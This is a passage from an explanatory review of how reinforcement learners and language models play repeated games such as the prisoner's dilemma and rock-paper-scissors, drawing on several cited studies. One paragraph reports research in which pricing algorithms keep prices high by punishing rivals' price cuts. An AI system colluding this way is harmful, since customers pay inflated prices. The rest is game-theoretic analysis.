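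With exploration, the players sometimes experience CD and DC. Bertrand and colleagues proved that if the learning and exploration rates are small enough, the players are very likely to reach either WSLS or the alternating rule. This is a weaker guarantee, because two players using the alternating rule cooperate only half the time. The researchers also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of the two rates. Cooperation was more likely when both rates were low, and no run reached it when the exploration rate was 20 per cent.

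They saw a similar progression in deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. They first trained the network against a player choosing at random, which taught it to defect. They then had it play against itself while its exploration rate fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Because the network had only four possible inputs, they could measure how often it cooperated after each outcome. It began to cooperate after CD, then after DD and CC, and reached WSLS at about iteration 6,000, when it stopped cooperating after CD.

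### Two separate learners

Sharing a table makes it easier to escape from defection. When the table changes to favor cooperation, both players start cooperating in the same round and each gets R. If each player had its own table, the first to try cooperating would usually get S and learn that cooperation does worse than defection.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, gave each player its own table and random starting values. They used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates toward the average value of the next move, including exploratory moves, instead of the best value. The payoffs in their main example were T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2.

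Exploration makes WSLS harder to sustain because it disrupts mutual cooperation. Without exploration, WSLS can last in this game if δ is above 0.5. According to Barfuss and Meylahn's formula, δ must be above 0.60 at an exploration rate of 10 per cent and above 0.93 at 30 per cent, and no δ is high enough at 40 per cent.

They then asked how often the learners would reach WSLS, and found that the answer depends on how the learners use their experience:

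- **Perfect information and full-size steps.** Each player knows the other's current rule and switches immediately to the best reply. There are 256 possible pairs of starting rules, and at most four of them lead to WSLS, or 1.6 per cent.
- **Perfect information and small steps.** At δ = 0.99, up to 40 to 50 per cent of the random starting tables lead to WSLS if the learning and exploration rates are below about 0.1.
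- **Learning from actual rounds.** Each player keeps its rule fixed for a batch of rounds, then updates its table using what happened in them. In runs with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, the share of pairs using WSLS rose to more than 80 per cent.

The batches contain chance variation, so the players' estimates are sometimes wrong. Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize, but do not prove, that these errors lead players to abandon constant defection and grim more easily than WSLS. Their simulations are consistent with this explanation, since the shares of constant defection and grim rose at first and then fell while the share of WSLS kept growing.

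The jump from 40 or 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent involves a change in learning rate as well as noise. The batch runs used a rate of 0.3, while the learners with perfect information did best at rates below 0.1. But Barfuss and Meylahn repeated the batch simulations with many other settings, and in a large proportion of them nearly all pairs used WSLS after two million rounds. This did not happen when the learners explored too much.

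### How much depends on the set-up?

The three studies differ in payoffs, starting values and partner, which is relevant to the objection that researchers can get WSLS by choosing the right ones.

| | Usui and Ueda | Barfuss and Meylahn | Bertrand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1.5, 1, 0, −0.2 | 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 |
| δ needed for WSLS without exploration | Above 0.67 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.125 |
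| δ used | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Exploration rate in the main runs | 1% | 1% or 10% | 0% or more |
| Starting values | All 0 | Random | Optimistic, favoring defection |
| Partner | Fixed rule | Separate learner | Copy with the same table |
| How often WSLS resulted | Not reported | More than 80% of pairs in the batch runs | Always without exploration, if the conditions hold |

The objection about payoffs is correct. All three studies used games in which WSLS can last, and in Bertrand and colleagues' game a player gains only 0.2 by defecting against a cooperator, so these results give no reason to expect WSLS from Q-learners playing with the standard payoffs.

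Starting values are a smaller problem. Bertrand and colleagues' proof requires particular starting values, but Barfuss and Meylahn's pairs usually reached WSLS from random ones. The same simulations also remove much of the objection to self-play, because each player had its own table. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on self-play, and cite these results as evidence that cooperation is still common without it. However, separate learners keep switching between rules, so they use WSLS most of the time but don't adopt it permanently.

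Barfuss and Meylahn's two players still used the same learning method and settings and started learning at the same time, so their success does not show that either would reach WSLS when paired with a different kind of learner.

Whether learners arrive at WSLS also depends on how long they train. In Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, high levels of cooperation took about 100,000 rounds when the players learned in batches and about a million when they updated after every round. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that a 1996 study by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found little cooperation between two learners because it used too few rounds and too little exploration. An experimenter who stops early may report defection where a longer run would have produced WSLS.

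These details matter in practice because many firms use software to set prices. Two competitors who both keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, and one who undercuts the other is defecting. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which Q-learners kept prices high by punishing price cuts. They also cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only if more than one competitor used it.

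High margins do not show which rule the software follows. Bertrand and colleagues note that even Q-learners with no memory can cooperate some of the time, although they cannot store a separate response to a rival's price cut. To find out whether a program follows WSLS, an investigator would have to look at its Q-table or see what it does after one firm cuts its price and after both do.

### Does the rule survive a new partner?

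If the table is fixed after training, a program that learned WSLS will follow it with any partner. This is not always a good idea, because WSLS earns less than an unconditional defector it plays against. In Bertrand and colleagues' game, though, playing WSLS against a defector would lower the program's payoff by only 0.1 per round.

A program that keeps learning may soon abandon WSLS. Suppose a player in this game has learned the exact long-run values for WSLS against a WSLS partner. After mutual defection, cooperating is then worth 9 and defecting 8.24. After a last round of mutual cooperation, the player meets an unconditional defector. It still learns with α = 0.1 and does not explore.

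| Round with the new partner | Last outcome | Player's move | Value of cooperating after DD, following the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | Cooperate | 9.00 |
| 2 | CD | Defect | 9.00 |
| 3 | DD | Cooperate | 8.72 |
| 5 | DD | Cooperate | 8.47 |
| 7 | DD | Cooperate | 8.25 |
| 9 | DD | Cooperate | 8.04 |
| 11 | DD | Defect | 8.04 |

In the even-numbered rounds, the player defects after being exploited. By round 11, cooperating after mutual defection is worth less than defecting, so the player defects again and breaks the rule. The first ten rounds fit WSLS perfectly, so someone who watched only those could easily mistake the player for one that follows a fixed rule.

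Other partners would change the rule in other ways. Usui and Ueda's results imply that a learner paired with a tit-for-tat player for long enough would move toward unconditional cooperation if it gave enough weight to later rounds. This might take a long time, because two cooperating players rarely visit the rows of the table that would have to change. Until then, the learner would keep most of WSLS in its table, while its moves would fit both WSLS and unconditional cooperation.

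Changing partners during training can also affect what players learn. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) compares learners in stable pairs with learners who meet many others briefly. Each learner adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff. In stable pairs this usually fails to reach the best outcome for both, but brief encounters in a population can reverse the direction of learning. When learners also have some choice of partner, a large population can reach the best possible payoffs.

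## What patterns do language models show in rock-paper-scissors?

Several language models from 2024 and early 2025 strongly tended to downgrade after a loss, switching to the move their previous one would have beaten, even against an opponent that exploited this. Some stronger models from 2025 found patterns in their opponents' moves sooner than people did and exploited them. These results come from different models in different games, so neither describes language models in general.

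### Six models against each other

Zheng and colleagues repeated both of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, using language models in place of people. They tested GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and V3 and R1 from DeepSeek. Three of these (o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1) were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

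A win with rock earned 4 points and left the loser with 0. Any other win earned 3 and left the loser with 1, and a tie gave each player 2. The instructions said only that a win earned more than a tie and a tie more than a loss. The models, like the people in the original experiment, had to learn the exact payoffs from the results. They also had to give a reason before each move.

Every model played three 50-round games against each of the other five and three against itself. That makes 21 pairings, 63 games and 126 records of play, or 21 records per model. (The article's appendix counts 45 games because it leaves out those in which a model played itself.)

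At equilibrium, a player in this version of the game chooses paper half the time. The models instead chose each move about a third of the time, as people had, but split their choices more evenly than people did.

The models' moves depended significantly on the last result in 63 of 126 records (50 per cent), compared with 36 of 90 human records (40 per cent). This gap probably understates the difference, because the human games had 100 rounds and the models' games only 50. If a player had the same tendencies as the invented one in the earlier chi-square example, the test would detect them in about 65 per cent of 100-round records but only about 35 per cent of 50-round records. The models' moves must therefore have depended on results more strongly, or in more of the records, than the percentages suggest. The test is also less reliable on short records, because some cells of the table have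 few observations.

The count is weak evidence of how many of the models react to results, because three models that always react and three that never react would also produce 63 positive records out of 126.

### Which way the models switched

After a loss, many of the models downgraded more than 60 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o and o1 did so more than 70 per cent of the time. A player choosing at random would downgrade after a third of losses.

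Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 also tended to downgrade after a win. This is the opposite of win-stay, so neither model followed win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) even loosely.

Downgrading after a loss is the best reply to an opponent who repeats a winning move, and downgrading after a win is the best reply to one who downgrades after a loss. Suppose Claude has just beaten GPT-4o's scissors with rock. GPT-4o will probably downgrade to paper, which would beat another rock, but Claude wins again if it downgrades to scissors.

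Claude's habit could come from thinking one step further than GPT-4o, or simply from a tendency to downgrade whatever the outcome. The rates after wins and losses fit both explanations. Neither Claude model can have consistently expected the opponent to repeat its last move, because it would then have repeated its own move after wins.

### The same habit against two bots

Each model then played three 50-round games against each of two bots. The WSLU bot usually repeats a winning move and upgrades after a loss. The WDLS bot usually downgrades after a win and repeats a losing move. The table gives each model's average net wins per game.

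| Model | Against WSLU bot | Against WDLS bot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +12.33 | −6.33 |
| o1 | +5.33 | −6.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.00 | +0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.67 | −5.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.00 | −20.33 |
| **Average** | **+4.50** | **−6.44** |

Correct play would earn about 30 net wins in 50 rounds against either bot. Over three games this short, a random player's average is typically 3 or 4 net wins above or below zero, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The clear exceptions are GPT-4o's success against the WSLU bot and R1's failure against the WDLS bot. The averages across all six models are more reliable because each comes from 18 games.

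A fixed habit would produce almost exactly these averages. Suppose a player downgrades after 60 per cent of losses, stays after 20 per cent and upgrades after 20 per cent, and chooses at random after wins and ties. After losing to the WSLU bot, this player wins the next round with probability

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.52

and ties or loses with probability 0.24 each. After losing to the WDLS bot, the player loses again with probability 0.52 and wins or ties with probability 0.24 each. In the long run, the player wins 39 per cent of rounds and loses 30 per cent against the WSLU bot, but wins 30 per cent and loses 41 per cent against the WDLS bot. Over 50 rounds that comes to about +4.3 and −5.7 net wins.

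Downgrading after a loss happens to be the correct response to the WSLU bot and the worst possible response to the WDLS bot. The models' positive score against the WSLU bot is therefore no evidence that they had learned anything about it.

R1's scores seem to reflect a stricter version of the same habit. A player who downgraded after every loss and otherwise chose at random would score about +9 and −22. Other rules could produce similar scores, so the scores alone cannot confirm that R1 did this, but nothing in them suggests that its longer reasoning helped it understand the bot.

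### Are these human habits, applied more rigidly?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models use the same rules of thumb as people but apply them more rigidly. There is good evidence that the models failed to adapt. After wins, people repeated their move over 20 percentage points more often against the WDLS bot than against the other bot, which was the right adjustment. The models played similarly against both bots and kept downgrading after losses.

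The size of people's advantage over the models is less certain. Zheng and colleagues give people's average net wins as 2.01 against the WSLU bot and 6.42 against the WDLS bot. In the original study, people averaged 4.72 and 19.10 over 100 rounds. Halving those figures to allow for shorter games gives 2.36 and 9.55, which still don't match those Zheng and colleagues give. They may have used only the first 50 rounds of each human game, before people had learned much. People beat the WDLS bot on either set of figures, whereas the models lost to it.

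The claim that models are more rigid than people, because models all respond alike while people vary, is harder to support. The human records came from 90 different people, while the model records came from six models that each played many games. One person's repeated games would presumably also be more alike than games by different people. A fair test would compare how much one model's games vary with how much one person's do.

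There is also little support for calling the habit humanlike. Zhang and colleagues' players showed only weak trends in the direction of their shifts, although downgrading was the most common step after a loss in most of the group games at Zhejiang University. A language model could also downgrade based on a crude prediction that the opponent will repeat its last move, rather than in reaction to losing.

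### Newer models against fifteen bots

Wang and colleagues tested newer models in November and December 2025, using the 15 bots and 300-round games from Brockbank and Vul's experiment. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, a smaller model that anyone can download. Each played 20 games against every bot, or 90,000 rounds per model.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the seven bots with fixed rules, but less often than a player who knew each bot's rule would have. Their lead over people was largest against the two bots whose next move depended on the result of the previous round. People and GPT-OSS 120B did little better than chance against those two bots. Neither people nor any of the models succeeded against the most complex of the seven bots.

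The stronger models' main advantage over people was that they reached a similarly high win rate earlier in the game. GPT-OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it could not make good use of a long history.

The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 also did better than people against all eight bots designed to exploit the player's patterns. Against the two hardest bots, people and GPT-OSS 120B had win rates below one-third, while the three stronger models stayed slightly above it.

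Before every move, the models received a written record of all earlier rounds, while people had to remember the results they had seen. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from having the record rather than from better reasoning. GPT-OSS 120B had the same record and did worse than people, so the record alone was not enough to outperform them.

The three stronger models did well against a bot that follows the WSLU bot's rule after wins and losses, and against another that also reacts to results. Zheng and colleagues' models showed no such skill. Better models are one likely reason for the difference, but the later games were also six times as long, and the bots followed their rules more reliably. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with still earlier tests from 2024, in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play over ten rounds and GPT-4 did worse than people.

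### Searching for a program that predicts play

Win rates measure how well the models played but not how they chose their moves. To study those choices, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for short programs that predict a player's moves. Each program processes a game round by round and gives a probability for each possible next move.

The search started with a program that always gave each move a probability of one third. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a description of the task, some earlier programs with their scores, and one program to improve. It proposed changes to the code, and the system scored the new version. Promising programs became the starting points for later changes.

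A program could have up to ten adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate. The system fitted these numbers to half of the games, then scored the program by the probability it gave to the moves in the other half. This helps prevent overfitting, in which a program fits chance patterns in one set of games and then predicts new games badly.

The search also rewarded simplicity, using a measure from software engineering called Halstead effort. The measure counts a program's operators, such as plus signs, and its operands, such as variables and numbers. If a program has n₁ different operators and n₂ different operands, which appear N₁ and N₂ times in total, then

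**effort = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂).**

A program with ten different operators, used 40 times in total, and ten different operands, also used 40 times in total, has an effort of about 6,900. Doubling the program's length without adding new symbols quadruples its effort.

Programs that fit the data better are usually more complex. The researchers first discarded every program that another program beat on either fit or simplicity and at least matched on the other. The remaining programs form the Pareto frontier. From these, they chose the simplest one whose score on a separate set of games was within 0.005 of the best score. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores 0.333, so this choice loses very little accuracy.

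The resulting programs predicted play much better than guessing but far from perfectly. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, meaning it typically gave the model's actual move a probability of about one half. When the researchers multiplied all the payoffs by ten and had the model play again, the same program scored 0.462.

AlphaEvolve's best-fitting programs also predicted better than a behavioral game theory model that the researchers had extended for this purpose. The programs predicted as well as a neural network on games played by people and by GPT-OSS 120B, and better than it on games played by the other three models.

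### What the programs contain

All five chosen programs learn how much each move is worth and keep a model of the opponent. They predict the opponent's next move and lean toward the move that beats it. The table shows how the programs differ.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.1 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learns separate values for each pair of last moves** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
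| **Learns from moves it did not play** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Counts the opponent's moves** | Overall | After its last move | After its last move | After its last two moves | Overall |
| **Tends to repeat its own last move** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Tends to upgrade its own last move** | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The program for people keeps three counts of the opponent's moves, one each for rock, paper and scissors. The Gemini programs keep nine, because they separately count what the opponent plays after its own rock, paper or scissors. The GPT-5.1 program keeps 27. If an opponent keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors, the three overall counts stay equal and don't help predict the next move, while the nine counts soon show that paper follows rock.

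Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models probably won more because they kept more detailed models of their opponents. This would explain an advantage against an opponent who moves through such a cycle. It is a weaker explanation for the results against the two bots where the language models' advantage over people was largest. Those bots react to the last result, so predicting them requires both players' last moves, but even GPT-5.1's 27 counts cover only the opponent's moves.

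The values in the first row distinguish all nine pairs of last moves, but the program for people has them too, so the second row may matter more. After each round, the models' programs work out what the two unplayed moves would have earned and update all three values, while the program for people updates only one. That alone could make the models' programs learn faster. Removing one feature at a time and refitting the program would help show which features matter.

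None of the programs includes win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) as a rule, but the players may still have shown the pattern. A program that learns a value for each move given the pair of moves in the previous round can represent any memory-one rule, including WSLS or downgrading after a loss. Whether it follows such a rule depends on which moves have earned points so far.

### Are the programs explanations?

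Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses about how the players chose their moves, and suggest looking inside the language models for signs of the same calculations.

The search also had a strong starting bias. Its instructions told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in behavioral game theory and asked it to model human behavior. Most of the programs that fit well included learned values and opponent models, which are standard ideas in that field. These ideas may fit the data much better than the alternatives, or a language model with these instructions may tend to try them first.

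As another check, the researchers replayed the recorded games and had each program choose the moves. The programs' win rates were close to the players' own, especially against the bots with fixed rules. But each program received the real history before every round, which makes this an easier test than the full simulations in the study of fruit bats.

The programs are more convincing as a way of comparing players. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models' games almost as well as those of their own model. The program for people was significantly worse at predicting any of the language models, and the models' programs were worse at predicting people. The three stronger models therefore played more like one another than like people, whatever the underlying processes are.

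The human results, however, describe an average player, because the researchers fitted a single set of numbers to all 411 participants, most of whom played one game. If some participants tracked their opponents closely and others did not, the best simple program might describe neither group. Wang and colleagues expect that expert players would also show more detailed opponent models.

### A different program for human play

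Another automated search, AutoBM, reached a different description of how people play. Xie, Yu and colleagues introduced it in *Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*. Here too, language models propose and revise models of behavior, but they write them as formulas with plain-language explanations, which other software turns into code. The games came from an earlier study of people and had 50 rounds each.

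AutoBM's best formula gives each move a score with three parts. The first raises the score if the player has used the move recently, and the second lowers it if the player has used the move often in the last c rounds. The third adds points if the move won in those rounds and subtracts points if it tied or lost.

That last part is a softer version of win-stay, lose-shift. If c is 1 and the other two parts are zero, the player's last move gets a score of θ after a win and −θ after a tie or loss, while the other two moves get 0. The formula makes each move's probability proportional to e raised to its score. With θ = 1, the player stays after

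e/(e + 2) = 58 per cent

of wins and 16 per cent of ties and losses. As θ rises, the player approaches strict WSLS, with ties counting as losses.

AutoBM's formula predicted 44.3 per cent of people's moves, compared with 35.9 per cent for an ordinary win-stay, lose-shift model and 33.3 per cent for guessing. So the previous round's result alone barely helped predict these players' moves, but their moves and results over several rounds helped more.

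Unlike the program for people that AlphaEvolve found, the AutoBM formula doesn't model the opponent. The difference may come from the games, since AlphaEvolve's data came from people facing bots with patterns worth learning, or from how each system searched for a model. Both models are readable and predict well, but they differ on whether people pay attention to their opponents.

### Choosing at random

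A player who cannot find a pattern in the opponent's play should avoid patterns in their own. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was very bad at avoiding them. In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had two copies of the model play single rounds with no history, 100 times for each of seven versions of the instructions. The model chose rock 77 per cent of the time on average.

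The model still favored rock when the instructions were reworded. It chose rock 80 per cent of the time when the instructions named scissors first, 90 per cent when it was told to choose randomly, and 87 per cent when it was also told that randomizing was the best strategy.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software then draws one. At a temperature of 1, the setting Vidler and Walsh used, the software draws words according to those probabilities, so a model that chooses rock 90 per cent of the time has given it a probability of about 90 per cent. To play evenly, the model would have to give rock, paper and scissors equal probabilities, and telling it to be random does not necessarily make it do so.

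The model's choices were less lopsided in 100-round games in which it could see the history, averaging 40 per cent rock, 43 per cent paper and 17 per cent scissors. In a 1,000-round game with another version of the instructions, it chose rock in 77 per cent of the first 100 rounds and 89 per cent of the rest. Ties rose from 72 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 81 per cent in the rest, and the two copies of the model won 92 and 104 rounds over the whole game.

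Vidler and Walsh suggest that the copies may have been trying to avoid losing, but a tie and a loss both scored zero, so a player gained nothing by tying instead of losing. The preference for rock is also enough to explain the ties. If two players independently choose rock 89 per cent of the time and paper nearly all the rest, they tie in about 80 per cent of rounds. Ties hardly increased in the two other 1,000-round games, where the model did not settle on rock.

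This is frequency bias, unlike the sequential habit that Zheng and colleagues found.

A model may fail to randomize because it doesn't identify randomizing as the best strategy, or because it can't choose randomly. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated these two explanations using a different game, in which each player sends out seven horses one at a time. The best strategy is to pick randomly among the remaining horses. In every round, the software drew a random horse for each model, and the model could use that horse or choose another.

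When the instructions explained the best strategy, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash often used the random horse against each other. They chose deliberately against weaker models because those opponents were predictable. The weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, mostly ignored the random horse regardless of the instructions. This suggests that at least some models could recognize when to randomize if they were given a hint and a source of randomness.

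### Changing the names and the payoffs

Language models are trained on a lot of text about rock-paper-scissors, so they may repeat familiar moves and advice rather than work out what to do. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* by altering the game. In one version, scissors beat rock, rock beat paper and paper beat scissors. Another kept the usual rules but made paper beating rock worth 3 points instead of 1. A third combined both changes.

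Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large played 24-round games against copies of themselves and against simple programs. In the ordinary game, the Claude models were best at exploiting a program that repeated a fixed cycle of moves, while Mistral Large often detected the cycle late or not at all.

Reversing the rules made several models slower to adapt and less consistent, particularly Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, R1. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 changed little. The new payoffs were harder for the models, and many kept choosing the three moves about equally often. The models had the most difficulty when the rules and payoffs were both changed.

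Equal frequencies are a mistake under the new payoffs, but the right adjustment isn't obvious. It seems natural to play more paper, since paper can now win 3 points. If both players reason this way, scissors becomes the better choice. At equilibrium, a player chooses scissors 60 per cent of the time and rock and paper 20 per cent each. We can check this by working out what each move earns against such a player:

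- **Rock:** 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0
- **Paper:** 0.2 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0
- **Scissors:** 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0

A model that shifted toward paper would therefore be responding to the payoffs without having found the equilibrium. That could still be sensible, because paper is the best reply to an opponent who chooses evenly. Scores against a copy of the same model don't show whether it adapts well, because one player's gain is the other's loss and the two copies' scores will average about zero either way.

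Reversing the rules could also help explain why models downgrade after a loss. In the ordinary game, downgrading after losing with rock means playing scissors. If the model has merely picked up the sequence "rock, then scissors", it should still play scissors under the reversed rules, where that is an upgrade. If it instead expects the opponent to repeat the winning move, now scissors, it should play paper. Georgousis and colleagues measured scores, move frequencies and how soon the models adapted, but not transitions after each result, so their findings do not show which explanation is right.

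### Recognizing a rule and following it

Language models can have one of these two abilities without the other. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, an October 2026 study, models read records of 100 to 1,000 rounds and had to pick each player's strategy from a list. Some players chose moves at fixed frequencies. Others always played the move that beats the opponent's last move, always copied that move, or always played the move that loses to it.

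All seven model set-ups were worse at recognizing the players who reacted to earlier rounds than the other players, and the difference was significant for all but GPT-5. Longer records generally made the models less accurate. A standard statistical method identified every player correctly at every length, so the records contained enough information to identify the players.

The October study set a different task from the 300-round games in which GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models succeeded, which could explain why the results seem to conflict. In the 300-round games, the models had to choose one good move at a time against a single opponent, and could do that without being able to name the opponent's rule. In the October study, the models had to name the rules of two players whose game they had not played in.

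The researchers then asked four of the set-ups to continue the game as the players would. To test whether the models could apply a rule at all, they also had them predict one move at a time, giving them the correct history before each move. The next table shows how often the predicted move followed the player's rule. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Cases where the model had named the right rule | All cases |
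|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 66.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |

Each of these rules depends only on the opponent's last move, but GPT-5-mini broke the rule in 30 per cent of single moves even after naming it correctly. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost always applied the rule correctly one move at a time. When it had to continue a game for 1,000 rounds, it had more trouble following rules that depended on the previous two rounds, though it could still recognize the players who used them.

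The models had similar difficulty with sequences of the letters A, B and C unrelated to the game. When each letter depended on the eight before it, most models lost track of the pattern, and giving them the exact rule did not reliably help.

Move frequencies were a poor guide to whether a model had found the player's rule. In 42 per cent of the 282 continuations where the model had recovered the wrong strategy, its frequencies of rock, paper and scissors were still within 2 percentage points of the correct ones.

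## Which conditional strategies do language models use when cooperation is possible?

When the instructions describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in neutral words, language models mostly start by cooperating and continue as long as the other player does. They differ in how they respond to defection. Some of their responses resemble win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), but a small change in the payoffs or the instructions can make the same model appear to follow a different strategy.

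### Asking about every outcome

Two players who always cooperate never produce the outcomes that distinguish WSLS from other rules. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) therefore described each combination of moves the two players could have made in the previous round and asked the models for their next move, as a single letter with no explanation. They labelled the moves L and R and gave payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but did not name the game.

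Each model answered 50 times for the opening move and 50 times for each of the four outcomes. The table shows how often it cooperated. Each outcome lists the model's own move first.

| Model | Opening | CC | CD | DC | DD | Closest strategy, according to Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | WSLS |
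| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | Between WSLS and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver is the strategy (1, 0, 1, 1), which defects only after the other player has exploited it. It differs from WSLS only after DC, when WSLS defects again and Forgiver returns to cooperation.

No model followed WSLS exactly, and Gemini's WSLS label is doubtful. Gemini cooperated after mutual defection 42 per cent of the time. WSLS always cooperates in that situation and grim never does, so Gemini's rate is slightly closer to grim's. In a later experiment, Gemini's rate was again 42 per cent, and Pal and colleagues labeled its strategy as similar to grim.

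Although the five models' answers differ, every model cooperated in every round of all 15 games when the researchers had them play each other and said that the game would last at least ten rounds. Nobody could have used those records to distinguish the five strategies.

The differences would matter after a mistake. If two Forgiver players are matched and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. Any further mistake restores cooperation, so in a long game with rare mistakes they spend about half the time cooperating and half taking turns defecting. They average 2.75 points per round, compared with nearly 3 for two WSLS players.

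Pal and colleagues also calculated how the five strategies would score against each other in 15 tournaments, one for each version of the experiment with neutral wording. Claude's strategy won 12 of them when each strategy also played a copy of itself. This is weak evidence that Forgiver is a good rule in general, because the models' scores differed mainly in games where Gemini opened by defecting. All the other models nearly always opened by cooperating and then kept cooperating.

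### What one round leaves out

Four of the five models ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model picks the most probable word instead of drawing one at random. A model that gives L a probability of 51 per cent would answer L nearly every time. A figure of 100 per cent therefore shows which answer was most probable, but not how probable it was. Nor are 50 repetitions of one question equivalent to answers from 50 different players.

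The question also described only one earlier round, so the answers could only form a memory-one strategy. When Pal and colleagues described two earlier rounds, some of the rules changed. With one round, Claude always returned to cooperation after exploiting the other player. With two, it did so only if the other player had exploited it in the round before that, and it always defected after the other three possible outcomes of that earlier round.

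When GPT-5 knew about only one previous round, in which the other player had exploited it, it never cooperated. When it also knew that it had exploited the other player one round earlier, it cooperated 92 per cent of the time. Tit-for-tat would defect in both cases, so GPT-5's cooperation in the second case would end a cycle of retaliation that tit-for-tat would continue.

### Changing the payoffs

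Pal and colleagues next varied x, the number of points a player gave up in a round by cooperating, whatever the other player did. Each player got 10 points for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 + x and the cooperator got 0. In a very long game, WSLS is an equilibrium against itself if x is at most 5.

The next table shows how often each model cooperated after mutual defection.

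| Model | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 5 | x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 34% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 94% | 74% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 100% | 86% | 38% |

Gemini and GPT-4o almost never cooperated after exploiting the other player, regardless of the cost of cooperating, so their responses to mutual defection determine whether they look more like WSLS or grim. At a cost of 1, GPT-4o followed WSLS almost exactly. At a cost of 2, it was close to grim, although WSLS would still have been an equilibrium.

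Four of the models broadly cooperated less as the cost of cooperation, x, rose, which makes sense. Claude used Forgiver at every cost from 0 to 9 and changed strategy only at x = 10, where mutual defection yields the same payoff as mutual cooperation and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

### Changing the length and the wording

The original instructions said the game would last "several rounds". Adding a sentence that gave the probability of the game ending after each round had very different effects on different models.

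Llama's cooperation after exploiting the other player fell from 98 per cent to zero when the sentence gave a probability of 1 per cent, and remained at zero when the probability was 50 per cent. Llama therefore seems to have reacted to the presence of the sentence rather than the number in it, while Claude reacted to neither.

As the probability of the game ending rose from 1 to 50 per cent, GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting the other player fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 100 to 64 per cent. Its strategy therefore looked most like WSLS in the shortest games, where WSLS is furthest from being an equilibrium.

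Pal and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o switched from grim to a version of WSLS when the instructions mentioned a probability of ending, but their data do not settle this. When that probability was 1 per cent, GPT-4o cooperated after 34 per cent of mutual defections according to one table in their supplement and 82 per cent according to another. The lower figure would make GPT-4o's strategy closer to grim.

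When the models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The others cooperated to the end, although defecting in the last round earns more whatever the other player does. In a separate test with a single round, Llama cooperated all 50 times, while Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never did. Llama's cooperation in the ten-round game may therefore have depended little on the prospect of future rounds.

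One extra sentence about how to play could also change the strategy completely. The labels in the next table are approximate.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Play like a pro." | WSLS | Grim | Grim | WSLS | Grim |
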